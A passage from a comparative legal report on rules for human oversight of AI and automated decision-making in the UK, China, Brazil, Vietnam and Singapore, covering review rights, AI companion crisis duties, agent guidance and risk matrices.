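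An organisation such as a lender can have staff decide each application, or it can automate the decisions and offer a review to anyone who asks. If the software refuses an application, the lender should tell the customer what data the software used, what period the data covered, which risk factors it identified and whether another company's data influenced the decision. The customer can then send in missing evidence, such as proof of a new salary.

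The person who reviews the refusal needs similar authority and training to someone involved before the decision, and should see the original facts as well as the customer's new evidence. The lender must respond within one month, or three if the request is complex. Unlike Colorado's law, Article 22C does not limit human review to what is commercially reasonable. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor the results of reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. It does not discuss the opposite case, in which reviewers never change a decision.

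The rights under Article 22C do not apply when a human is involved in the decision, even if the loan officer makes a mistake. Human involvement similarly takes a tool outside California's rules. Other duties may provide some of the missing protection. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities, notes that wider data protection law and public-sector rules often require transparency and human review even where the automated decision rules do not apply.

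The reform also gives companies less reason to appoint human reviewers, whether nominal or real. Under the old Article 22, a company without an exception had to involve a person or stop making the decision, so it had a strong reason to appoint someone who would merely approve the results. Now it can automate the decision openly if it provides the safeguards.

### Weaker rules for the police and intelligence services

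The 2025 Act added parallel rules for law enforcement to the Data Protection Act 2018 (sections 50A to 50D). They cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police can withhold all four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For instance, if software selected a suspect for surveillance, the police could keep this from the suspect, but an officer would have to reconsider the choice. A suspect unaware of the decision could not correct a mistaken identity, so the protection would depend on the officer finding the mistake in the police's own data.

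For the intelligence services, the Act sets a much lower threshold for human involvement. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside these rules if an officer could have stepped in but never looked at it, although that would not count as meaningful human involvement under Article 22A.

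### The minister's power and the code of practice

Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to declare by regulations that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use the power to protect people, by ruling that approving a whole batch of decisions with one click is never meaningful involvement. A minister could also rule that checking a sample is enough, contrary to the ICO's draft.

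The minister can add to the four safeguards but cannot amend Article 22C to remove any. The minister's power over the definition of meaningful human involvement partly offsets that limit, because under a broad definition the safeguards would apply to fewer decisions.

While the 2025 Act was going through Parliament, the government also committed to a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026). Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that regulations requiring the regulator to write the code came into force on 12 May 2026. Arnold & Porter expect the code in 2027. It will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases and the regulator will have to consider it in enforcement.

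Until then, organisations have only the draft guidance. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had planned a final version for the summer. But the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator was also collecting evidence until 20 November on AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as booking and buying for someone. Rijo reports that this evidence will inform the code.

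### The arguments over the reform

*UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith, says that the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safeguards against unfairness. The ICO points out that automation can also benefit the people concerned, through faster and more consistent decisions based on criteria that an organisation can audit.

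There is less evidence that Article 22 itself held companies back. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO cites a survey in which 34 per cent of larger firms named regulatory compliance as a barrier to adopting AI, but that figure covers regulation of every kind. The ICO also cites business leaders who blame unclear rules, but clearer guidance on the old article might have helped them as much as a new article.

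Digital rights groups, including Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch, opposed the change while the bill was before Parliament, as did the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The main argument against it is that safeguards help only people who understand the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it, whereas a prohibition protects people even if they take no action. The ICO warns that people in financial difficulty, children and people with certain disabilities may be less able to challenge decisions. It also reports that 91 per cent of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, although this figure does not show whether such decisions cause harm.

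The safeguards also depend on enforcement. The regulator can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of global turnover, whichever is higher, but a complaint can lead to a fine only if the regulator acts on it. *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that in June 2026 critics accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action. Although the dispute was about complaints in general, it weakens the case for replacing a prohibition with rights that people must assert for themselves.

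It is hard to tell how many decisions the reform affects. The ICO's impact assessment reports that 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. In finance, 55 per cent of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The ICO infers that many systems keep some human involvement. But these figures rest on companies' own descriptions, and the ICO found in its report on recruitment tools that most of the organisations it examined had wrongly described solely automated decisions as decision support.

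### No duty to design for oversight

Articles 22A to 22D apply to the organisation responsible for a decision. They do not require a company that only sells the software to give reviewers an override, an explanation of each score or a warning about the system's weaknesses. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to do this. The ICO says UK organisations should use systems with an audit trail of the key points in each decision, but a housing association that cannot find such a product has no right to demand one under data protection law.

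The buyer's main tool is the contract. Arnold & Porter report that AI-specific terms are increasingly common but not yet standard in existing supplier agreements. A large bank can negotiate for better explanations, while a small charity will probably have to accept the product as it is. UK buyers may still benefit from the EU's rules, since a supplier that sells the same system in both markets has little reason to remove its oversight features for UK customers.

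Data protection law also does not cover AI that makes no decisions about people. Articles 22A to 22D do not require anyone to supervise software that controls the pressure in a water network, even if a fault could endanger a town. Any such duty must come from safety or sector-specific law, such as the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 for self-driving cars.

In July 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Two members of the House of Lords introduced their own bills, but neither became law. Lord Clement-Jones's bill of September 2024 would have required public authorities to assess the impact of their automated decision systems, much as Canada does, and Lord Holmes's bill of March 2025 would have created an AI regulator. The statutory code will cover both the development and use of AI, but only where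 personal data is involved, and it cannot impose a general design duty that the underlying law does not contain.

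## China: oversight duties spread across separate rules

China has no general AI law and no single legal definition of human oversight. Jia and Long, of the law firm Han Kun, pointed out in January 2026 that regulators have to build on older statutes, such as those on privacy and cybersecurity. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI legislation in its plan for 2026, according to PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. For now, separate rules cover different parts of human oversight, with some protecting the individual and others helping the state control what people read and watch.

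The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not mention human control or require companies to provide it.

### The right to refuse an automated decision

The closest Chinese equivalent to Article 22 of the GDPR is Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. If an organisation uses automated decision-making for a decision with a major impact on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse to let the organisation decide solely by automated means.

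If an online lender's software cuts a shopkeeper's credit line, the shopkeeper can ask why and refuse to accept a decision made by software alone. The lender would then presumably have to involve an employee or restore the credit line, but Article 24 does not specify which, set a deadline or describe the authority the employee needs. A voluntary national standard from 2020, GB/T 35273, recommends a complaints channel and human review of such decisions.

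Like the Korean right, this one helps only people who object. It is broader in that Article 24 has no exceptions for decisions based on consent or a contract. But Article 24 also has no test of meaningful human involvement, so a lender could argue that a decision is not solely automated if an employee signs it.

The privacy law carries much heavier penalties than China's AI-specific rules. Serious breaches can cost a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of its annual turnover. People can also sue an organisation that rejects their request, and if they suffer damage, the organisation has to prove it was not at fault.

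### Human intervention as content control

The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, expressly require "manual intervention", but mainly to shape what content users see. Article 11 requires services such as news feeds and video apps to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and user choice. These services must also prominently display information that conforms to "mainstream" values, including on the first screen, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows.

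An editor who removes a story from the list of popular searches is a human on the loop, but the editor's task is to keep the list acceptable to the authorities. This oversight does not help a reader whom the algorithm has misjudged.

Other articles in the same rules do protect individuals. Users can switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels they are based on. Services that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that ride-hailing and food delivery platforms must now build human override functions into their algorithms. A dispatcher could then, for example, extend the deadline if an app gave a courier 20 minutes to cross a flooded district.

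Two later sets of rules focus on content. The deep synthesis provisions of 2022, which cover AI-generated or altered text, images, sound and video, require providers to review users' inputs and the results by "technical or manual" means, so a company can leave this review to software. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) makes providers responsible for the content their services produce. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, delete it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

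Technical standards set out the details. In 2024 TC260, a standards committee that works with the Cyberspace Administration, published tests for the training data and output of generative AI. People must check at least 4,000 randomly selected items of training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. They must also check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Some of the tests concern discrimination or privacy, but many concern politically prohibited content. Article 24 of the privacy law sets no comparable figures for how carefully a person must review a refused loan.

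### When a user of an AI companion is at risk

China's rules on human-like interactive AI come closest to requiring emergency human intervention for an individual's benefit. They cover services offered to the public, such as virtual partners, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued the final measures as Order No. 21 on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July.

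The Cyberspace Administration's draft of 27 December 2025 would have required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm. The final measures, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated in full (2026), do not include this duty.

| | Draft, Article 11 | Final measures, Articles 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user clearly raises suicide, self-harm or a similar extreme situation | The provider finds that the user is clearly in an extreme situation that threatens life or health, such as self-harm, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss |
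| Who acts | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| How quickly | Prompt contact, with no time limit for the takeover | Prompt contact, with no fixed time limit |
| Whose contact details | Minors and older people, at registration | Users in general |

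If the provider of a companion app detects extreme emotional swings in a user, the app must promptly generate messages that calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If the user writes that they are about to take an overdose, the provider must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have required an employee to take over the conversation from the chatbot in that case.

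The final measures do not clearly require an employee to do anything. Software could recognise the message, display a helpline number and call the woman's sister automatically. Providers must have content management staff suited to the size and type of the service, but Article 13 does not require these staff to read or answer the woman's messages. The sister is the only person the measures clearly involve, and she cannot correct or stop the system, though she may be able to reach the woman.

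Singer and Sheehan call the proposed takeover requirement logistically complicated in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026). If one in ten thousand users of an app with 100 million monthly users triggered it each month, staff would have to take over more than 300 conversations a day, some of them at night. They also cite legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

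Daum's objection is weaker when the user has agreed to speak to a trained counsellor. The approach in the final measures has a similar weakness, because calling a relative also reveals something the user may have wanted to keep private. The measures require providers to protect privacy while identifying and responding to risks, but they contain no express exception for a guardian who contributes to the risk, such as a violent parent.

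The emergency duty also depends on whether the service counts as human-like interaction. The final measures exclude customer service, work assistants and study tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a member of TC260, to apply the draft whenever a system meets two of three conditions: it is recognising emotions, the results affect its answers, and it responds in a structured, empathetic style. This test could cover an office assistant that a user starts to confide in, which a test based on product type might miss.

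Providers must assess the safety of a service before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The draft would have required the assessment to cover human takeovers. The final version requires it to cover how providers identify users in extreme situations, respond to emergencies and manage interventions. A regulator could therefore question a provider that relied entirely on software, although the measures set no required response time or minimum number of staff.

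Where other laws provide no penalty, fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. They can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. The fines are low partly because China has no AI statute. They are set by ministry rules, and the State Council has capped fines in such rules at the same two maximums.

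Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a greater threat to a large company. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down user-created characters around 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Both apps kept their general assistants, and ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to its separate companion app. Smaller companion apps kept running, so some users may have moved to companies with fewer staff to handle a crisis.

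### Ethics review before a system is in use

In early April 2026, ten government departments published trial measures on AI ethics review, which took effect immediately. The measures apply to universities, companies and other organisations whose AI research or development may pose ethical risks, for example to life, health, human dignity or public order. These organisations must set up an ethics committee, or use an outside review centre if they have no suitable committee.

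Under Article 15, reviewers must consider whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" a system's basic operation (Geopolitechs' translation). They must also check whether there are plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It must generally review approved projects at least once a year.

Some systems need a second review by outside experts. China Electronics News lists three types:

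- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

Software that opens a dam's floodgates by itself would probably belong to the third type. The experts would review the committee's assessment of whether operators could intervene, with follow-up reviews at least every six months. A system that steers public opinion needs the same extra review even if it poses no physical danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the 2025 draft as protecting both human lives and the Communist Party-led social order.

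In an ethics review, a committee considers human control as a condition before it gives approval. The measures do not require a stop button or specify who must use it, and the committee may consist largely of the developer's own employees. Developers can also avoid the outside review if their system already needs registration or approval under the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. The text republished by the Institute of Physics, CAS, refers to other laws for penalties and sets no fines itself.

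### AI agents, doctors and judges

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued policy guidance on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The guidance calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent can make autonomously. It also calls for users to know about the agent's autonomous actions and have the "ultimate decision-making authority" over them.

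A travel agent of this kind might compare timetables autonomously, ask before buying a ticket and leave the user to sign any contract. The guidance does not assign particular actions to the three groups. It is also unclear whether users must be able to stop an action in advance or only reverse it later. The difference matters for payments, which users may be unable to recover.

The guidance protects "users", who may not be the people a decision affects. For example, it promotes the use of agents in credit approval. If a bank uses one this way, the bank is probably the user and keeps the final decision, while the loan applicant has to rely on Article 24 of the privacy law. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar gap.

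The guidance directs government policy and does not set penalties for companies. Sensitive sectors would be subject to registration, testing and product recalls, while office work and entertainment would rely mainly on self-assessment and industry rules. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of agents escaping human control are overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. These limits work only if someone sets them before the agent acts and notices when it approaches them.

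Medicine has stricter rules. Health ministry rules from 2022 bar AI software from replacing a doctor in an online consultation. They require the doctor who sees the patient to issue any prescription personally, and they expressly ban prescriptions generated automatically by AI. The 2026 guidance encourages agents that help diagnose diseases and draft treatment plans, but requires them to comply with existing law. An agent may therefore suggest a drug, but the doctor must decide whether to prescribe it.

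The Supreme People's Court set a similar limit in December 2022. AI may not replace a judge's decision, its results are for reference only, and users can decline its assistance or stop using it at any time. The 2026 guidance promotes agents that review evidence and generate legal documents. A judge who signs a draft judgment after a quick glance would formally remain the decision-maker, and the court's 2022 opinion sets no minimum standard for how closely judges must read such drafts.

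### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers human control across all sectors. The first version, from September 2024, advises users in important sectors not to rely completely on AI for decisions, to record when people reject the AI's decisions, and to be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. Version 2.0, from September 2025, lists ultimate human control among its principles for trustworthy AI.

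The framework is guidance, so a power company that kept no record of rejected decisions would not break the law merely by not following it. But regulators can turn its contents into binding rules. Singer and Sheehan note that version 2.0 listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk, and the draft rules on AI companions followed about three months later. The advice on recording rejected decisions could become binding in the same way, but none of the rules described here yet makes it a general duty.

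### Who has to provide oversight

China has no equivalent of the EU's general division between provider and deployer. The responsible organisation depends on which rule applies.

| Chinese rule | Who must act | Role of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law, Article 24 | Organisation making the decision | Remedy when someone refuses a solely automated decision | Protect the individual |
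| Recommendation rules, Article 11 | Service provider | Duty to have manual intervention | Control content |
| Deep synthesis rules, Article 10 | Service provider | Review by people or software | Control content |
| AI companion measures, Article 13 | Service provider | Duty to intervene and contact someone, but no staff takeover | Protect the individual |
| Ethics review measures | Organisation doing the research or development | Duty to have a committee check users' control | Both |
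| Online medical rules | Doctor and medical institution | Duty to have a doctor decide | Protect the individual |

Placing the duties on the service provider works well when one company builds and runs a companion app, because that company can improve the detection of suicidal messages and hire people to respond. It works less well when a small company builds the app on another company's model, because the small company has the users' emergency contacts but the model's developer may know more about how often the model misses warning signs.

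Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in the social science journal of Sun Yat-sen University, criticise the measures for not making clear whom they regulate. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The final text is less clear on this than the draft because it omits the draft's definition of a provider.

In the EU, an ordinary text-based companion app would not usually be high-risk, so the oversight duties for providers and deployers would not apply to it. Both sets of duties would apply to a bank's credit-scoring system. In China, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law obliges the bank to respond if a borrower refuses a solely automated decision, but it does not require the software's developer to equip the bank's staff to review such decisions.

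## Brazil and Vietnam: two adaptations of the EU's risk-based model

Brazil and Vietnam have both followed the EU in attaching human oversight to a class of high-risk AI systems, as South Korea did with its high-impact class. Vietnam's law has been in force since 1 March 2026, while Brazil's is still a bill. The bill would give affected people a right to human review, which the EU's AI Act does not. Brazil briefly included a similar right in its data protection law but removed it before anyone could use it.

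### How Brazil lost its human reviewer

Brazil adopted its General Data Protection Law (LGPD) in August 2018. Article 20 let people request review "by a natural person" of decisions that affected their interests and were based solely on automated processing of their personal data. It expressly covered profiles of someone's work, consumption, credit or personality.

In December 2018 President Temer deleted the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into law. When Congress converted the measure, it restored a softer requirement that a person carry out the review, under rules from the data protection authority that would take account of an organisation's nature and size or the volume of data it processed.

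President Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. According to the veto message, human review of every such decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It would also interfere with credit risk analysis, which would reduce the supply of credit and affect inflation and monetary policy. Congress let the veto stand.

The argument about cost has some merit for a lender that refuses thousands of small loans a day. But the right applied only on request, and the paragraph already allowed the authority to set lighter rules for small companies, which would clearly have suited a start-up with few customers.

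The LGPD took effect in September 2020, so the requirement of a human reviewer never applied. People can still request a review, and if they ask, the organisation must explain the criteria and procedures behind the decision. It may withhold the explanation to protect trade secrets, but the authority may then audit the system for discrimination.

Suppose a bank's software cuts a customer's overdraft and the customer asks for a review. The bank can correct any wrong data and run the program again. This would fix an error such as a salary entered with a digit missing, but if the data are correct and the model misjudges the customer's circumstances, the second run would give the same answer. A court could still read "review" as requiring a person, but the article's history makes that reading harder to justify.

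### What the AI bill would require

A commission of jurists drafted Brazil's Bill PL 2338/2023, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023. The bill requires human supervision of high-risk systems in order to prevent risks to people's rights and freedoms, as the law firm Campos Thomaz explains in *Memorando Projeto de lei sobre inteligencia artificial no Brasil* (2023). The original high-risk list included credit rating, the identification of people, the administration of justice, autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis.

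The 2023 text lists almost the same five abilities for human supervisors as Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act. It omits the EU's condition that the system must stop in a safe state, which matters more for autonomous vehicles than for credit-scoring systems.

The Senate rewrote the bill before passing it. The Senate's version kept the requirement of human supervision, according to Vilela in the newspaper BSB Capital, and prohibits systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. It also distinguishes between developers, distributors and deployers, as Congresso em Foco reports in *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*.

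The bill is less clear about who must employ the supervisors. The 2023 text imposed governance measures on both suppliers and operators of high-risk systems. It listed what "the people responsible for human supervision" must be able to do, but did not require either the supplier or the operator to appoint or train them. A hospital and its software supplier could each assume that the other had done so. Bravo (2025), in a thesis at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, likewise found significant gaps in how the bill would put human supervision into practice.

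The bill departs furthest from the EU in the rights it gives affected people. The original version, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), included rights to contest a system's decisions and to "human determination and participation" in them, allowing for the context and the state of the technology. In the Senate's version, people affected by high-risk systems can obtain an explanation, contest the result and have a human review the decision. In their explanatory statement, the jurists said their aims were to protect the individual, whom they saw as the most vulnerable party, and to give companies predictable rules. One of their examples was software that assesses who is eligible for credit.

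This would restore part of what Brazil removed in 2019. The new right is wider than Article 20 of the LGPD in that its wording does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a bank could not avoid it just by having an employee sign the refusal. But it covers only high-risk systems, while Article 20 covers automated decisions of every risk level. The bank customer would gain a human reviewer only if the final law classes the overdraft software as high-risk.

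The right to human review is also qualified. The 2023 text excused operators where review was demonstrably impossible, provided they found another effective way to reconsider the decision. The Senate's version takes account of context, risk and the state of the technology. A company could argue that no employee can usefully review the output of a model that weighs hundreds of variables. If regulators accepted that argument, they would defeat the purpose of the right, because people most need a reviewer when they cannot see for themselves where a model went wrong.

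According to Brasil de Fato, a redraft during the negotiations removed most of the rules in Article 58, including a guarantee of human review for automated decisions that affect workers. Workers would instead have to rely on the general right to human review, which depends on the system's risk class.

The bill allows fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation and caps fines for companies at 2 per cent of turnover.

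### Where the bill stands

The Senate approved its substitute text on 10 December 2024, with four recorded votes against, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The newspaper Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reports that the government has added a companion bill that would create the national system for regulating AI.

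In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Congress then put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

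The Senate's version is the latest text adopted by either house, and the Chamber can still change it. If it does, the Senate must consider the changes. The president could then veto individual provisions, as Bolsonaro did in 2019, and lenders would probably raise the same objection to a clause that gives borrowers a human reviewer.

Human review could also return through a separate bill. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of consumers who use AI, which includes human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). That bill also has further stages to pass.

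### Vietnam's AI Law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15) on 10 December 2025. As Park notes, it replaced the AI provisions of a law on the digital technology industry that the Assembly had adopted six months earlier. Those provisions had been in force for two months when the new law took effect.

One of the law's principles is that AI serves people and does not replace their authority or responsibility. People must keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in all the systems' decisions and behaviour. This is wider than anything in the EU's AI Act, which requires oversight only of high-risk systems. But the specific duties that implement the principle depend on the system's risk class.

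| Class | Systems it covers |
|---|---|
| High risk | Those that could significantly harm life, health, lawful rights and interests, the national or public interest, or national security |
| Medium risk | Those that could confuse, influence or manipulate users who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or with content it generated |
| Low risk | All others |

The provider classifies the system before anyone uses it, and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. The law's criteria are the system's field of use, how many people it reaches, and its effect on human rights, safety and security. They do not include whether a person makes the final decision. Under the law's wording, a provider therefore cannot lower a system's risk class by adding a human reviewer, although it often can in South Korea.

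The EU defines its high-risk class through detailed lists in the Act. Vietnam's lawmakers used a general definition and left the list of high-risk systems to the prime minister, which makes the list easier to update but harder for companies to predict. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which drafted the law, presented risk-based management as a way to control serious dangers without holding back innovation.

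The law separates developers, who design or train a system and control its technical methods, from providers, who put it on the market under their own name. A company that does both has both roles. Park advises countries that adapt the EU's model to keep such roles legally distinct, because South Korea caused confusion by merging them.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. The deployer must use the system for its intended purpose and ensure that people can still intervene during use. Developers have no separate duty to design for oversight, although they must help correct or suspend a system after a serious incident.

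Suppose a bank buys high-risk software that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud. The provider must include a way for staff to lift a freeze, and the bank must keep that function available. The law does not specify how quickly staff must act, what training they need or whether they must review a freeze before it takes effect, so a single employee with access to the function and a long backlog might be enough to comply.

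The rules on compensation give the bank another reason to do better. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has used it correctly, the deployer must compensate the injured person. It can recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this. A customer who missed a mortgage payment because of a wrongful freeze could claim the loss from the bank, but this would require proof that the freeze caused the loss.

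The law leaves much of the detail to other instruments. The government sets the procedures for classification, notification and conformity assessment by decree, and the prime minister's list also determines which systems need certification by an outside body before use. These instruments can make the duty to allow intervention much stricter than it is in the law, or leave it as general.

Systems already in operation on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. They can keep running in the meantime unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm and suspend them. A hospital that has used the same diagnostic software since 2025 must therefore comply by 1 September 2027. The EU's transitional rule sets no such deadline for a private hospital that keeps the same system.

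### Comparison with the EU

| | EU | Brazil (bill) | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the system be designed for oversight? | Yes; the AI Act lists five abilities | Yes; the 2023 text lists nearly the same five | Yes, but without a list of abilities |
| Must the deployer appoint competent people? | Yes, with training, authority and support | Not expressly in the 2023 text | No; it must maintain the ability to intervene |
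| Can the affected person demand a human decision? | Not under the AI Act; the GDPR gives a limited right | Yes, through review of high-risk decisions, with qualifications | The AI Law gives no general right |

Both countries have adopted the EU's design requirement more fully than its staffing rule. A provider that already sells in the EU could meet the design requirement in all three jurisdictions with much the same product. Deployers need people to carry out their duty, but neither country's text requires as clearly as Article 26 of the EU's AI Act that these people have competence, training and authority.

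This omission would matter less in Brazil if the right to human review became law, because a refused applicant could at least test whether the company had someone able to reconsider the case. But a Brazilian regulator would have to set conditions for the reviewer, as Colorado's Act does. Otherwise, a company could satisfy a request by having an untrained employee confirm the score.

In Vietnam, supervision depends mainly on the authorities. A customer with a frozen account can complain or claim compensation, but the AI Law does not oblige the bank to have a person decide the case again. A bank that keeps a working override may have done all that the law expressly requires, even if nobody uses it.

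## Singapore, Japan and Australia: voluntary guidance on how much oversight to use

Singapore, Japan and Australia have no general law that requires people to oversee AI. Their governments publish voluntary guidance instead. Singapore gives the most detailed advice on how much oversight a system needs, and in 2026 it added a framework for AI agents.

### How Singapore matches oversight to harm

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is a voluntary guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) for organisations that deploy AI at scale. It distinguishes three approaches to human oversight. A doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, but makes the final diagnosis, is in the loop. A driver who changes a navigation system's route because of traffic is on the loop (the PDPC's term is "over the loop"). When the human is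 out of the loop, the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them. The EU's AI Act will not allow this third approach for high-risk systems.

An organisation chooses among these approaches by estimating how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. It rates each as high or low, which gives a two-by-two matrix. The PDPC illustrates the method with an online shop that recommends food based on customers' browsing and past purchases. The table applies it to a hospital's diagnostic software.

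| | Food recommendations | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | The customer sees products they do not want | The patient gets the wrong treatment, or none |
| Severity | Low, because the customer decides whether to buy | High |
| Probability | High or low, depending on the software | Depends on how often the software misjudges such patients |
| Reversible? | Yes | Often not |
| Approach | Human out of the loop | Human in the loop |

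The PDPC does not assign an approach to the two high-severity squares, although its example of the doctor suggests keeping a human in the loop for diagnosis. It also tells organisations to consider other factors, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could realistically take part. In high-speed financial trading, for instance, nobody could approve each trade. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC advises organisations to let a person take control, or to make sure the system can shut down safely if human control is impossible.

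The result depends on which harm the organisation considers. If the shop's software recommended a snack containing peanuts to a customer who had asked for nut-free food, the harm could be severe, and the customer might not notice the mistake before eating the snack.

Organisations make these estimates themselves and weigh the risks against their commercial objectives. Computer Weekly reported that Singapore's DBS Bank used the matrix for its anti-money laundering model and chose a human over the loop. A company in Singapore can choose its own level of human involvement and does not have to publish its reasoning, whereas a Canadian federal department must accept the level set by its published score.

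### Limits on what an agent can do

The matrix works best for a single kind of decision with a foreseeable harm, but an agent may choose its own steps, change databases and make payments. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also acts as the PDPC, has published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA first issued it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

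IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent before they switch it on. They should give it only the tools and data it needs, make it follow a set procedure where possible, and have a way to take it offline. For example, an agent that handles invoices might be allowed to prepare payments from one account but not to access payroll. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to written instructions, because an agent can "forget" an instruction or an attacker can get round it. Employees should not be able to give an agent permissions they do not have themselves.

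One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user's confirmation; a reviewer later audits a sample |
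| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

Dayos classes everything in the top row as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it cannot recover confidential files that someone has already copied.

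### Why people cannot approve every step

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agents' work "impractical at scale". If a company ran 200 agents that each took 300 actions a day, reviewing all 60,000 actions for 30 seconds each would take 500 hours a day, or the full working time of more than 60 people. The reviews would also slow the agents down. If each approval took five minutes, an agent would spend 25 hours waiting for approval of one day's actions.

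Even that much review could miss errors that spread from one step to the next. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to an order that is too large or too small at a later step. The person who approves the order may see a normal quantity from a normal supplier, with no sign that the inventory figure was wrong.

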